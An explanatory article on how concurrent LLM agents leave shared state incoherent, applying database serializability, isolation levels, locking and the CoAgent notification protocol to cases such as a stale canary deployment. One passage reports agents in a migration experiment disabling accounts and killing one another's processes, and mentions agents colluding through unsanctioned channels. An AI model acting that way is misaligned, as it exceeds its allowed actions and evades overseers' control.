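# Incoherent shared states produced by individually reasonable AI agents

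## What an incoherent shared state is

Shared state is anything that several AI agents can read and change, such as a code repository, a database or a document. It is incoherent when the agents' work does not fit together even though each agent's own task looks done. An agent here is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools that read or change things outside it. The problem has become practical because developers now run agents side by side. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) mentions coding products that start teams of agents on one job, and one that coordinates up to a hundred.

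Since the 1970s, database engineers have studied what happens when many programs change the same records at once. Designers of replicated data types, configuration tools and cluster software have worked out guarantees of their own. Those guarantees depend on assumptions about the programs writing the data, such as that they finish within milliseconds or that an engineer can say in advance what they will read. Language models break several of these assumptions, so how much of the older theory still applies to them is an open question.

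### Two agents and a canary

Lyu and colleagues measured a small case of an incoherent shared state on a live cluster, a group of machines on which software such as Kubernetes runs many containers. A container is a program packaged with everything it needs to run, and it starts from a template called an image. For each service, the cluster holds a deployment, an object that records which image the service uses and how many copies of it should run.

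A faulty release had put the wrong image on three deployments, named geo, profile and reservation. Agent A had to find every affected deployment and restore the right image. Agent B's separate job was to prepare a canary for geo. A canary is a trial copy of a service that takes a small share of live traffic before a general release. B was to read geo's current image and create a deployment named geo-canary with the same image and no copies running until the next release window.

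| Time (seconds) | Action | What the agent then believes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A lists the deployments | Three services need repair |
| 4.5 | B reads geo's image | This is the image to copy |
| 6.1 | B creates geo-canary with that image | The canary matches geo |
| 8.2 | A restores the three images | The incident is over |

Both agents reported success. At the end, geo was running the right image, but its canary was set to use the bad one. The canary had no running copies, so no alarm went off. The damage would have begun at the release window, when live traffic reached the canary.

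The canary is left with the bad image only if the two agents' work overlaps. If A finishes before B starts, B copies the repaired image. If B finishes before A starts, the canary gets the bad image, but A then finds four faulty deployments in its sweep instead of three and repairs them all.

Giving each agent its own objects to write would have made no difference, because the agents never wrote to the same object. A changed existing deployments, and B created a new one. A last-second check would not have helped B either. At 6.1 seconds geo still ran the bad image, so a second look would have returned the same answer. B's information went out of date only at 8.2 seconds, when the canary was already in place. A's list, however, was old by the time of the repair, and a fresh listing would have shown the canary.

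The researchers arranged this collision by taking A's task word for word from AIOpsLab, a Microsoft Research test suite for agents that operate cloud systems, and writing B's task to clash with it. The case shows that two ordinary-looking tasks can produce the failure, but not how often they do. The exact timing also matters little, since A's repair of geo landed at 15.7 seconds in a replay with a notification mechanism added.

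### How an agent reads and writes

Each agent works from a private context, a running text that holds its instructions, its output and the result of every tool call. New text goes at the end and earlier text stays unchanged, which lets the provider reuse computation already done on it. The agent can read or change things outside its context only through tool calls.

An agent's copy of a value does not update when the shared value changes. Suppose an agent reads a setting as 5, and another agent then changes it to 7. The first agent's context still contains the 5, and it keeps reasoning from that value until it reads the setting again or some mechanism notifies it of the change. An agent's view is what it has read so far and therefore believes about the shared state. A stale read occurs when an agent acts on a value that another agent has changed since the first agent read it.

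Lyu and colleagues distinguish blind writes from read-modify-writes. A blind write sets a value regardless of what was there before. A's repairs were blind writes, and they are idempotent, so restoring geo's image twice has the same effect as restoring it once. A read-modify-write builds on the existing state, as when an agent appends an entry to a list, and doing it twice leaves two entries. An agent working alone will rarely notice the difference, but with several agents it partly determines whether anyone can repair a write that was applied in the wrong order.

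*Position* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that builders of multi-agent systems should put concurrency control first. It describes what can go wrong when agents save whole files rather than individual changes. Two agents read the same file of utility functions. One speeds up a function, the other fixes a bug in a different function, and each saves its own version of the file. The later save erases the earlier agent's work without either agent noticing, an error known as a lost update.

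The longer an agent works from one view, the more exposed it is to such accidents. Yang and colleagues stress that an agent thinks for seconds or minutes while a simple tool call takes milliseconds, a difference they call temporal asymmetry. Others may therefore change the environment several times while the agent thinks. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) collected about 4,300 sessions in which 43 developers used the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. The median step showed this asymmetry, with the model spending 4.9 seconds generating text and the tools taking 0.1 seconds.

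On average, however, the tools took longer than the model, at 16.8 seconds against 11.5, because a few calls were very slow. Calls of more than a minute made up 4 percent of the total but 85 percent of tool time. The split varies across workloads. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) reports that the model accounts for 71 to 98 percent of running time across its benchmarks. *AgentCgroup* (2026) reports 40 to 45 percent, but its running time includes starting containers and agents.

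This disagreement does not matter much for coherence, because the exposed interval runs from a read to the last write that depends on it, and a ten-minute test run lengthens it as much as ten minutes of reasoning. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent took 4.3 minutes on average to complete a user's request, with a median of 38 seconds. Even the median is about 38,000 times as long as a one-millisecond database transaction.

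### Two tests, and where they come apart

The canary's final state is wrong in two distinct ways. First, it breaks an invariant, a requirement that the shared state must always meet. Here the invariant spans both agents' work and requires the canary to match the live service. Second, the state could not have arisen if the agents had worked one at a time, in either order. Serializability is the database term for the guarantee that every outcome could have arisen that way. Yang and colleagues draw a similar distinction between consistency, a property of the system as a whole, and isolation, under which each agent's work proceeds as if no other agent were there.

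A state that no serial order produces may be harmless. Suppose two agents must each append an entry to a ten-entry log, noting how many entries they found. If they run one at a time, they write "10" and "11". If both read the log before either writes, both write "10", which neither order could have produced. The duplicate does no harm if nothing depends on the number, but the log is broken if a program uses the number as a unique key.

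Harmless interleavings also occur in real coding runs. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which a main agent had written and built a program before one of its sub-agents replaced two of the files with a different design. The main agent noticed and had to do extra work to reconcile the mixture, but the result still passed the official test. A stale read can also be harmless. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (Khan, 2026) concedes that an agent that had seen the fresh value might have written exactly the same thing.

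Khan's opening example shows the opposite case, a bad state that a serial order does produce. A flight-booking agent reads a trip date of 14 June and spends several seconds drafting the reservation. Meanwhile, the user moves the trip to 21 June through another agent, and the first agent then books the flight for the 14th. Khan constructed the scenario to show a failure with no fault at any layer of the software, and the result is incoherent because the flight contradicts the trip. But the same contradiction would arise if the flight agent finished before the date was changed, because nothing instructs whoever changes the date to look for existing bookings. With that instruction, both serial orders would end well, and only an overlap could still cause the contradiction.

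In the original version of an experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), three agents are each told to port the same program to a different language. Whichever agent goes last, two of the three instructions end up unfulfilled. Lyu and colleagues would classify this as faulty specification, because their theory assumes tasks in which each agent starts from a state that satisfies its premises, whatever order the agents run in, one after another.

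A shared state is therefore better called incoherent when it breaks a required invariant that spans several agents' work, even though each agent's own task looks done. Asking whether the agents could have produced the same state by working one at a time helps identify the cause, because it separates accidents of timing from badly set tasks. An engineer can also apply this test without a list of requirements. Such requirements often exist only in somebody's head, and Lyu and colleagues had to write them out by hand for every pair of tasks they tested. However, the test can raise false alarms, as it does for the log with two tens.

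Some runs never reach a final state to test. In an example from Lyu and colleagues, one agent must set x to half of y, another must set y to half of x, and each is told of every write the other makes. If both values start at 8, both agents read 8 and write 4. Each then learns that the number it relied on has changed and corrects its own value to 2. Each correction makes the other agent's value wrong again, so the values keep halving without end. If the agent responsible for x had gone first, x would have ended at 4 and y at 2, and the work would have stopped. The loop continues because both agents promptly correct their values and neither knows whose value takes precedence. Such a run is also incoherent, because at every moment some agent's finished work is already out of date. The halving loop is a theoretical example, but some runs in Anthropic's migration experiment had not settled when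 the four hours ended, although those agents had irreconcilable orders from the start.

### Which agents count as benign

Many failures in multi-agent systems are simply one agent's mistake. Li and colleagues report a planning error of this kind in a job with a 40-minute limit. The main agent divided 22 commands among 20 sub-agents, assumed that they had two hours, and waited. The deadline arrived before it could assemble or test anything, and the program passed 92 of 440 tests. In another of their runs, two sub-agents each deleted and recreated the same temporary folder for their own test data, and one of them carried on with the other's files. Each agent's actions would have been unremarkable if it had been alone on the machine.

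In 1,062 parallel runs, Li and colleagues counted 804 coordination failures, of which 267 (33.2 percent) concerned shared state and merging. That figure includes overwrites that did no lasting harm, so it is not a rate of incoherent results. It suggests that collisions over shared state account for a large minority of failures when coding agents work in parallel, and that poor planning and supervision account for most of the rest.

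Hostile conduct is a separate problem from an incoherent shared state. Anthropic's three migrating agents soon took one another for saboteurs and began disabling accounts and killing competing processes. An agent that does this is no longer benign, even if its original orders were innocent. Secret collusion is also different, because the agents coordinate too well. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson) discusses recent cases of agents cooperating through unsanctioned channels. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) distinguishes miscoordination from both conflict and collusion. Miscoordination occurs when agents with compatible goals fail to act compatibly, as in the canary example.

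All this assumes that the agents behaved reasonably, and the canary case gives some reason to doubt that. A ran a closing check before finishing. The new canary appeared in the list, and A judged that it was outside the incident it had been asked to fix. But if the same canary had existed at the start, A's sweep would have counted it as a fourth faulty deployment, at least according to Lyu and colleagues' account of what happens when B goes first.

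Lyu and colleagues assume that an agent, run alone from a state that satisfies its premises, will finish with its intent met. This is a sound starting point, but it doesn't cover how an agent should respond to changes it notices along the way, so a fuller definition adds a condition on conduct. An agent acts reasonably if it would have completed its task with no other agent at work, and if each of its steps follows from its instructions and its view at that moment. A benign agent acts reasonably in this sense and has no hostile aim. An agent can meet this definition without acting in the best possible way or guessing about other agents that nobody has mentioned.

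B meets it easily, and A more narrowly. A's instructions covered deployments that a faulty release had left on the wrong image, and the canary was created after that release. Changing an object with an unknown owner without instructions is also risky. Still, A could have mentioned the canary in its report, and a more careful agent probably would have. Lyu and colleagues write of this run that "No stronger model would act differently", which is fair for the steps up to the repair but looks too strong for the closing check. If A's instructions had covered every deployment on the bad image, whatever its origin, skipping the canary would have been A's own mistake.

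## Serializability and weaker guarantees for concurrent changes

In database theory, a transaction is a group of reads and writes treated as a single unit. It commits when its changes become final and aborts when the system discards them. For agents, the natural transaction is usually the whole task.

Papadimitriou (1979), in *The Serializability of Concurrent Database Updates*, calls an interleaved run serializable if it has the same overall effect as running the users' transactions one at a time in some order. In his simplest counterexample, two users both read a counter before either writes a new value. Each adds one to the same number, so the counter rises by one, although running the transactions one after the other, in either order, would have raised it by two.

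In Papadimitriou's model, a transaction reads some variables, performs "a possibly lengthy local computation" and then writes some variables. This also describes an agent fairly well, although he had database programs in mind. Two runs are equivalent only if they would end with the same values whatever the transactions compute and whatever values the variables start with. A run is therefore not serializable just because its final values happen to match those of a serial run.

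### The dependency graph

Applying this definition directly means searching all possible serial orders for one that matches. Papadimitriou proved that this problem is NP-complete, so there is probably no efficient general test. Engineers use a stricter test that runs quickly. It starts from a graph with one node per transaction and an arrow from one transaction to another whenever the order of their actions puts the first before the second.

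Adya (1999), in *Weak Consistency*, found the existing definitions of the weaker guarantees either imprecise or too restrictive, and restated them in terms of such graphs. An arrow from A to B can arise in three ways:

- B reads a value that A wrote (read-from).
- B overwrites a value that A wrote (write-order).
- B overwrites a value that A has already read (read-then-overwritten).

The transactions can be listed so that every arrow points forward if and only if the arrows form no cycle. Running the transactions in that order gives the same result as the original execution.

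Adya also covers searches. Suppose one transaction looks up all employees in the sales department, and another then adds a new employee to that department. The new record did not exist when the search ran, but adding it changes what the search would have found. The addition therefore creates a read-then-overwritten arrow from the transaction that searched to the one that added the record. A change that leaves the search result the same creates no such arrow, because extra arrows would rule out harmless runs.

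The canary case needs this rule. Agent B created another deployment with the wrong image after agent A had listed the existing ones, and A replaced geo's image after B had read it.

```
      A listed the faulty deployments before B added one
  A  ---------------------------------------------------->  B
  A  <----------------------------------------------------  B
      B read geo's image before A replaced it
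```

The upper arrow puts A first and the lower one puts B first, so no serial order fits. A's closing check adds another arrow from B to A, because the list now included the canary that B had written. A's two listings are enough to form a cycle on their own, because the first fits only a run in which B has not started and the second requires B to have finished.

The test can reject a run that is serializable. Suppose A reads a setting, B overwrites it without reading it, A writes a new value, and then C overwrites that without reading it. The test rejects this run because A's read requires A to come before B, while A's later write requires B to come before A. But the run ends as if A, B and C had run one at a time in that order, because A read the original value and C's value was the final one.

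A more practical difficulty is that the graph requires a complete record of reads. Agents search whole repositories and list everything in a cluster, and Lyu and colleagues point out that a tool call can affect more than the objects it names. Their system relies on tool builders to declare what each tool reads and writes. If a declaration omits a read, the graph lacks an arrow, and a bad run may pass the test.

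### Why the guarantee matters, and what it assumes

Papadimitriou gives a short argument for serializability. A transaction is correct if, run by itself, it always takes a state that meets the invariants to another state that meets them. If a serializable run of correct transactions starts in a state that meets the invariants, it also ends in one, because in the equivalent serial order each transaction starts from such a state and leaves another for the next.

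The argument works even if nobody has written the invariants down, but it requires every transaction to be correct when run alone. This is harder to ensure with agents. Kung and Papadimitriou (1979) defined a transaction system as a database and a set of prespecified programs, which an engineer could inspect in advance. An agent chooses its steps as it works, and may choose different ones if given the same task again.

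Lyu and colleagues keep the older theory's premise but require success instead of correctness, and a language model succeeds only some fraction of the time. Suppose each of ten agents, working alone, would preserve the invariants 95 percent of the time, and that failures are independent and no later agent repairs them. Running the agents one after another would then preserve the invariants in only about 60 percent of runs. Serializability would do no better, because it guarantees only an outcome that some serial run could have produced.

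The premise can also fail when no agent makes a mistake. In the flight-booking example, moving the trip breaks the match between flight and trip even when nothing else is running, so the argument does not apply.

However, serializability forbids some harmless runs, such as the one that left two tens in the log. Kung and Papadimitriou showed why a general-purpose system has to accept this. *Discussing "An optimality theory of concurrency control for databases"* (2019) reports their result that serializability is the best one can hope for given only syntactic information, roughly which objects each transaction reads and writes. To permit more runs safely, a system needs some information about what the data mean.

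### Single operations and several stores

Serializability is easy to confuse with linearizability, which concerns the real-time order of single operations. *Linearizability* (Herlihy and Wing, 1990) requires each operation to appear to take effect at one instant between its call and its response. Once one agent has finished writing to a file, any read that another agent then starts must return the new contents or newer ones.

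The canary case could occur in a linearizable system. At 4.5 seconds, B asked for geo's image and received the image geo had at that moment. The error came from combining several such answers over several seconds, which linearizability does not prevent.

Serializability does not involve real time. Suppose an agent repairs a service and reports success, and a second agent then reads an outdated copy of the data and reports that the service is still broken. The run is serializable because the second agent can be placed before the first in the serial order. Strict serializability excludes this run by also requiring the serial order to match real-time order.

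Herlihy and Wing also call linearizability a local property, in a passage quoted in *Serializability, linearizability, and locality*. This means that if every object is linearizable, so is the whole system. Serializability is not local. Suppose two agents, A and B, use two databases. In one, A reads a record that B then overwrites, and in the other, B reads a record that A then overwrites. Each database's graph has a single arrow, so each database is serializable by itself, but the combined graph has a cycle. An agent that works across a code repository, a database and a cluster can therefore produce an incoherent state even if each system is serializable. Preventing this requires either one scheduler for all three systems or compatible rules in each.

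An agent may rely on some information that is not in any database. *When AI Agents Commit* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a purchasing agent that reads stock levels, looks up a vendor's certificate, applies a spending policy and checks for a manager's approval before it submits an order. If the issuer revokes the certificate while the agent is reasoning, the order can still commit as part of a serializable database history. Comparing checksums would not detect the revocation, because the text of the certificate has not changed.

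He and Yu propose a stronger guarantee, which requires that all the values the agent saw still hold at a single moment and stay protected until the order is final. Their prototype blocked all the anomalies they injected in a suite of 28 test histories. However, the guarantee requires trusted software to capture everything the agent sees. It also requires a way to keep outside facts, such as the certificate's status, from changing, which many outside services will not offer.

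### Weaker isolation levels

Full serializability leaves less room for concurrent work, so databases also offer weaker isolation levels. *A Critique of ANSI SQL Isolation Levels* (Berenson et al., 1995) showed that the official definitions of these levels were ambiguous, and compared the levels by the errors each allows.

Under read committed, a transaction reads only committed values, but these may change between reads. This permits lost updates. In an example from Berenson and colleagues, two transactions read a value of 100. One adds 20 and commits 120, then the other adds 30 to its old reading and commits 130, so the first increase is lost. Read committed also permits read skew, in which a transaction reads one object before a change and a related object after it. Suppose two accounts hold 50 each and someone transfers 40 between them. A transaction that reads the paying account before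 the transfer and the receiving account afterwards gets 50 and 90, which add up to 140 instead of the true total of 100.

Snapshot isolation prevents both errors. Each transaction reads from a snapshot of the data committed when it started, so its reads are consistent with one another. It may commit only if no other transaction has since committed a change to any object it wrote. In the example with 100, the second transaction would have to abort. But this check doesn't cover the objects a transaction only read, so it can commit even if another transaction has changed them.

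The comparison below reduces Berenson and colleagues' version to four levels and four errors. A phantom is an object that enters or leaves a search's results after a transaction has run the search.

| Isolation level | Lost update | Read skew | Write skew | Phantom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read committed | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Repeatable read | Prevented | Prevented | Prevented | Possible |
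| Snapshot isolation | Prevented | Prevented | Possible | Sometimes possible |
| Serializable | Prevented | Prevented | Prevented | Prevented |

The names of isolation levels are unreliable. PostgreSQL's "repeatable read" is equivalent to snapshot isolation, according to *Aurora DSQL* (2026), which describes an Amazon database that offers only snapshot isolation. An agent developer who picks a level by its name may therefore get unexpected write skew.

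Adya defines the levels by the cycles they forbid. His version of read committed forbids cycles made only of read-from and write-order arrows, along with reads of aborted or unfinished work. Serializability forbids every cycle. Both arrows in the canary diagram are read-then-overwritten, so read committed would have allowed the run. Snapshot isolation would also have allowed it, because A and B wrote to different objects. A's closing check would then have returned the original list, without the canary, and so would not have revealed the problem.

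Yang and colleagues suggest choosing the isolation level by application. Agents that edit a shared codebase may need serializability, while read committed may be enough for agents in a debate, each working mostly on its own arguments.

For agents, though, the scope of a transaction matters as much as its isolation level. If every tool call commits its own transaction, even a database set to "serializable" makes only the tool calls serializable, not the tasks. Another agent can read the data when a task is half finished, or overwrite part of the result, so whole tasks get a weaker guarantee than read committed.

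### Write skew, and why separate writes are not enough

As the table shows, write skew is the error that snapshot isolation still allows. Suppose a database has two replicas, and at least one must stay up. Agent A has to retire replica 1 if replica 2 is up, and agent B has to retire replica 2 if replica 1 is up. Both agents check and see that both replicas are up. A then shuts down replica 1 and B shuts down replica 2, which leaves no replica running.

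Each task is correct by itself. If A goes first, B finds replica 1 down and leaves replica 2 alone. If B goes first, A likewise leaves replica 1 alone. The graph has an arrow from A to B because A read the status of replica 2 before B changed it, and an arrow from B to A because B read the status of replica 1 before A changed it. Snapshot isolation permits the run because the agents wrote to different objects. *A Critique of Snapshot Isolation* (2024) writes this pattern as r1[x] r2[y] w1[y] w2[x], where r1[x] means that transaction 1 reads x and w1[y] means that it writes y. Here x is the status of replica 2 and y is the status of replica 1.

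Write skew can also arise when agents only add things. Berenson and colleagues imagine a rule that a set of job tasks may not total more than eight hours. Two concurrent transactions each find seven hours of tasks and add a one-hour task, bringing the total to nine. Agents that share a budget or a quota could easily exceed it in the same way.

A standard remedy is to design tables so that any breach of a business rule forces two transactions to write the same row. *Aurora DSQL* reports that customers have built correct applications on snapshot isolation this way. For the replicas, that row could hold the number still up, and every agent would have to update it when retiring one. If two agents did so concurrently, the second to commit would have to abort. The remedy works for rules that an engineer knows in advance. It would be harder to apply to the canary, because the rule that geo-canary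 must match geo arose only with B's task.

Many developers take the simpler precaution of dividing up what each agent may write. Lyu and colleagues cite the agent teams in Claude Code, which are prompted to work on separate sets of files. This removes every write-order arrow between agents and so prevents lost updates. It leaves the arrows that come from reading, which alone produced the cycles in both the canary case and the replica case. Separate writes are guaranteed to be enough only if no agent reads anything that another changes during the run. Even when reading goes only one way, an agent may read one of its neighbour's files before a change that affects two files, and read the other after it.

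### Four agent hazards in database terms

Yang and colleagues argue that many failures blamed on poor communication between agents are classical concurrency anomalies. They describe four hazards: stale reads, lost updates, stale corrections, and mismatches between actions and messages. The lost update, in which two agents save different versions of a whole file, fits the database definition exactly if the file counts as one object, but the other three hazards fit less well.

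In Yang and colleagues' example of a stale read, one agent writes client code against the addresses in a configuration file while another agent updates the file. This gives a single arrow, from the agent that read the file to the agent that changed it, so there is no cycle. The outcome is the same as if the first agent had finished before the second began, so the run is serializable even though the client is out of date. A cycle appears only if the second agent was also supposed to update every client and searched for them before the new one existed. Similarly, in their other example, where one agent renames a function that another is about to call, the run that produces the broken call is non-serializable only if the renaming agent's job included fixing the callers.

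A stale correction occurs when one agent announces a plan, a second sends a correction, and a third starts on the original plan before the correction reaches it. The run again matches a serial order, with the third agent acting before the second, although Yang and colleagues treat it as another stale read. Any fault would concern real-time order. If the correction had already arrived in a shared mailbox when the third agent looked there and found only the old plan, the mailbox was not linearizable. If the correction was still on its way, no database guarantee was broken.

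The mismatch between actions and messages is an example from games such as Minecraft. One agent acts on a message about a future state of the world that another agent has already made impossible. If the message reported a fact, this would resemble read skew, because the agent would be combining an old report with a newer state of the world. But a message about an intention is more like a promise, and isolation levels do not ensure that agents do what they said they would.

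A system could therefore guarantee serializability and still suffer from three of the four hazards. Yang and colleagues are right that database vocabulary makes such failures easier to analyse, but fixing these three often means changing the task instructions or delivering messages faster.

### Khan's verified hierarchy

Khan defines anomalies for agents directly and has software check the proofs. His model consists of operations in which an agent reads some values, spends time generating, and then writes. The central anomaly is stale generation. Operation i exhibits it if another agent's operation j changes a cell c that i has read, so that

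read time of i < write time of j < write time of i,

and the value that j wrote to c differs from the value that i had read there.

Three further anomalies complete the main set. In a phantom tool, the agent plans to call a tool that disappears before the call. In a causal cascade, an operation stays in effect although the system has cancelled earlier work that it relied on. In tool-effect reordering, an operation's effects happen in an unintended order. Khan says classical isolation does not cover the phantom tool, although it looks much like a stale read if the list of tools counts as shared data. A model checker, which explores every possible state of a small system, produced an example of each anomaly with at most two agents.

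A guarantee could exclude any subset of the four anomalies, which gives sixteen possibilities. Khan picks a chain of five. Level 0 excludes nothing, level 1 excludes stale generation, and levels 2, 3 and 4 add causal cascades, reordering and phantom tools to the exclusions in turn. He admits that the structure is mathematically trivial and that he chose the order for practical reasons. His contribution is 274 machine-checked proof obligations, which show among other things that working mechanisms achieve each level.

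The evidence is strongest at level 1. Khan proved that his locking mechanism and a serializable form of snapshot isolation always prevent stale generation in his model. A default version, which skips the check for operations that write nothing, prevents it only if every operation writes. In one workload, this version let through 3 percent. For level 2, he replayed sessions from three model families, and the mechanism prevented the cascade in all 120 sessions in which a supervising agent had withdrawn a plan. He has tested levels 3 and 4 only on artificial schedules. The proofs assume a single shared store in which each operation's writes take effect together, so they do not cover an agent that works across several systems.

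Khan also used an open bug report to reproduce a silent lost update in deer-flow, an agent application from ByteDance. This shows that at least the simplest of these errors reaches released software. It is much less clear how often stale generation occurs. His tests found it in 1, 35 and 100 percent of sessions across three workloads, but he designed the workloads with the lowest and highest rates to give such results.

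Not every detected case matters, either. Khan measured how often an agent's decision would change if it saw the fresh value. The rate ranged from 0 percent for an agent that produced its work independently to 100 percent for one whose job was to assess what it had read.

Stale generation is a different test from serializability. In the canary case, it flags A because B created the canary between A's search and A's repairs, provided that the search counts as a read of the place where the canary later appeared. It does not flag B, because A changed geo's image only after B had created the canary. In the flight example, the test flags a stale booking that serializability permits, but it would miss the same wrong booking if the agent had made it just before the user moved the trip.

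## Locks, retries and repair when each task takes minutes

Database systems classically keep a concurrent run serializable either by making transactions wait for each other or by letting them all run and restarting some. Both methods still give correct results when the transactions are agents' tasks, but the longer each transaction takes, the more time is lost to waiting or repeated work.

### Waiting or starting again

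Under two-phase locking, a transaction must lock each object before using it. A reader takes a shared lock, which several readers can hold at once. A writer needs an exclusive lock, which it can get only when no other transaction holds any lock on the object. In the form Lyu and colleagues describe, a transaction keeps all its locks until it commits.

This rules out cycles in the dependency graph. An arrow from A to B means that B had to wait for a lock that A held, so A committed before B did. A cycle would require each transaction in it to commit before itself.

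Waiting can end in a deadlock. In the example of the two replicas, at least one must stay up, and each agent wants to shut down a different one. Agent A gets a shared lock on replica 2 to read its status, and agent B does the same with replica 1. A then needs an exclusive lock on replica 1 to shut it down, but B has locked it. B needs an exclusive lock on replica 2, which A has locked. Neither can continue, so the system picks one agent as the victim, undoes its work and lets the other finish. The victim then starts again, finds one replica down and leaves the other running.

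Optimistic concurrency control uses no locks while transactions run. The system records what each transaction reads and keeps its writes in a private buffer. When a transaction is ready to commit, the system checks whether any other transaction has since committed a change to something it read. If none has, all the buffered writes take effect together. Otherwise, the system discards the buffer and reruns the transaction. In the replica case, the first agent to finish would commit, and the second would fail the check, rerun and leave its replica alone.

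### Where the old assumptions break

Locking works well when transactions are short. A database may hold a lock for milliseconds, but an agent that keeps its locks to the end of its task blocks others for minutes. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Lin describes how agents at Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, claimed tasks in a shared file protected by a lock. Twenty agents slowed to the throughput of two or three. Some forgot to release the lock, tried to take a lock they already held, or changed the file without locking it. Cursor later reported that more prompting did not help. Software that takes and releases locks on the agents' behalf would prevent these mistakes, but the agents would still have to wait for each other.

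Optimistic control assumes that running a transaction again takes little time. Suppose that conflicts, in which another agent changes something a task has read, occur at random, on average once every ten minutes. A task of T minutes then passes the final check with probability e^(−T/10). The probability is nearly 100 percent for a one-millisecond transaction, but 61 percent for a five-minute task and 14 percent for a twenty-minute one. The twenty-minute task would need 7.4 attempts on average, or about two and a half hours. Stopping each attempt at the first conflict would cut this to 64 minutes. Yang and colleagues note that this requires a safe way to interrupt a model in mid-reasoning and restore its state.

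Both methods also work best when each transaction reads only a few objects. Agents read widely, so they would lock many objects under one method and have many chances to fail the check under the other. Many of these conflicts don't matter. If one agent has read a notes file and another then adds a log line to it, a strict check makes the first agent start over, even though nothing in its plan depended on that line.

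Optimistic control also requires the system to hold writes back until commit. An agent repairing a live cluster can't work this way, because it has to apply a change and see what happens before it can choose its next step. Locking lets writes take effect immediately, but if the system aborts an agent to break a deadlock, it must undo that agent's writes, and a cluster has no general command for that.

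Cursor's agents also tried optimistic control, in which a write fails if the state has changed since the agent last read it. Lin calls this simpler and more robust than locks. But the agents made small, safe changes, and none of them took on the hard problems. Cursor then separated planners, which create tasks, from workers, which carry them out, and reports that hundreds of workers could push to the same branch with few conflicts. This is a company's account of its own product and gives no conflict rates, but it suggests that how a project is divided can matter more than the choice between locks and retries.

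### CoAgent's protocol

CoAgent, the system built by Lyu and colleagues, relies on something ordinary transactions can't do. An agent can judge whether a change affects its plan, and can redo only the part that depended on the old value. The software therefore informs agents of conflicts instead of blocking or restarting them. It works as follows:

1. At launch, the framework gives every agent a rank. The final state must match a run in which the agents work one at a time in rank order.
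2. A read returns the value that the agent should see at its rank, as far as the framework can tell at that moment. It includes writes by earlier-ranked agents and leaves out writes by later-ranked ones. To make this possible, the framework keeps old copies of files and records the output of commands such as a listing of running containers.
3. A write takes effect on the live system at once, after the tool has saved whatever it would need to undo the write.
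4. When an agent changes something that a later-ranked agent has already read, the framework sends the later-ranked agent a notice with the new value. No notice ever goes to an earlier-ranked agent.
5. The notified agent decides at its next step whether the change matters. It then either ignores the notice or redoes the affected actions, even if it had already finished its task.

A write may arrive late, after a later-ranked agent has written to the same object. If the later-ranked write was blind, it would have replaced the late one anyway, so the framework records the late write without changing the live value. Otherwise, the framework undoes the later-ranked write and applies the late one, then either redoes the undone write itself or has the later-ranked agent redo it. An action that no tool can undo, such as a payment, has to wait until every earlier-ranked agent has committed.

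In the canary case, A ranked ahead of B. When A wrote its repair of geo, B received a notice, reread the image and corrected one field of the canary. B made the correction within 6.4 seconds of A's write and kept the rest of its work.

Under the opposite ranking, A would have received a notice about the new canary and had to recognise it as another faulty deployment, which it did not do in the uncoordinated run. So the ranking can determine which agent has to make the difficult judgement, and the framework assigns ranks before anyone knows where the conflicts will be.

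### Why notices must go one way

The ranking also stops the two agents from endlessly correcting each other when one must set x to half of y and the other must set y to half of x. The table compares the two kinds of notice when both values start at 8 and both agents read before either writes.

| Stage | Notices in both directions | Notices from x's agent to y's agent only |
|---|---|---|
| Start | x = 8, y = 8 | x = 8, y = 8 |
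| Both agents write | x = 4, y = 4 | x = 4, y = 4 |
| First correction | x = 2, y = 2 | x = 4, y = 2 |
| Second correction | x = 1, y = 1 | None needed |
| Third correction | x = 0.5, y = 0.5 | None needed |

Two-way notices turn a one-time instruction to halve a number into a rule that must keep holding. Only x = y = 0 satisfies both x = y/2 and y = x/2, and repeated halving never reaches it. If the agents rounded down to whole numbers, they would eventually reach zero, but neither serial order gives that result.

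x's agent ranks first, so it receives no notices about changes to y, and x stays at 4. The other agent receives one notice, halves the 4 and stops. This is the serial result, regardless of timing. Even if x's agent had read y after the other agent wrote 4, the filtered read would have returned 8.

The same reasoning applies to longer chains. The first-ranked agent gets no notices, so its writes stop changing once it finishes. After that, nothing can disrupt the second-ranked agent's work, and so on down the ranking. But agents near the end may have to correct their work many times before the agents above them stop making changes.

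### What the proof assumes

Lyu and colleagues sketch a proof that CoAgent's final state is the one a serial run in rank order would leave. It rests on three assumptions:

- Each agent would succeed if it ran alone, and the tasks make sense in any order.
- Agents act only through registered tools that correctly declare what they read and write, and they take in each notice before their next action.
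- A notified agent correctly judges whether the change affects its plan, and redoes exactly the actions that depended on the old value.

If these assumptions hold, every arrow in the dependency graph can be made to point from an earlier rank to a later one, so there is no cycle. The third assumption is the unusual one, because CoAgent relies on a language model to decide what to do about a conflict, while locking and optimistic control use software that always applies the same rule. If the model wrongly dismisses a notice, the run can end in an incoherent state without any alarm.

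The guarantee also applies only once all the agents have finished and no notices are in transit. Before that, the live system can be in a bad state. For example, a canary with running copies could have served real users from the faulty image until B corrected it.

The second assumption rules out the command line, which most coding agents use for almost everything, because a shell command doesn't declare what it reads or writes. Lyu and colleagues added a separate agent that builds declared, reversible tools on request. It built 25 tools over 71 cluster tasks. Working agents with these tools solved 63 of the tasks, while an agent with an ordinary shell solved 45. The researchers think the tools helped partly by making likely faults easier to spot, since an agent that sees a tool for listing service ports may think to compare ports. The comparison shows that declared tools need not make an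 agent less capable, but it doesn't test whether the declarations would be complete enough to prevent conflicts.

### The test on ten conflicts

To compare the methods, Lyu and colleagues took five tasks from AIOpsLab and five from WorkBench, a simulated office with calendars, email and customer records. Tasks in these suites do not normally interfere with each other, so they wrote a second task to clash with each one. They ran each pair ten times with each method, using the inexpensive model DeepSeek v4 flash. A run counted as correct if its result met hand-written conditions describing the outcome of running the two tasks one after the other, in either order.

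| Method | Speed relative to serial | Tokens relative to serial | Canary case (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent after the other | 1 | 1 | 50.2 |
| No coordination | About 1.5 | About 1 | 31.8 (wrong result) |
| Two-phase locking | 1.04 | Higher | 53.1 |
| Optimistic control | 0.93 | 1.83 | 63.7 |
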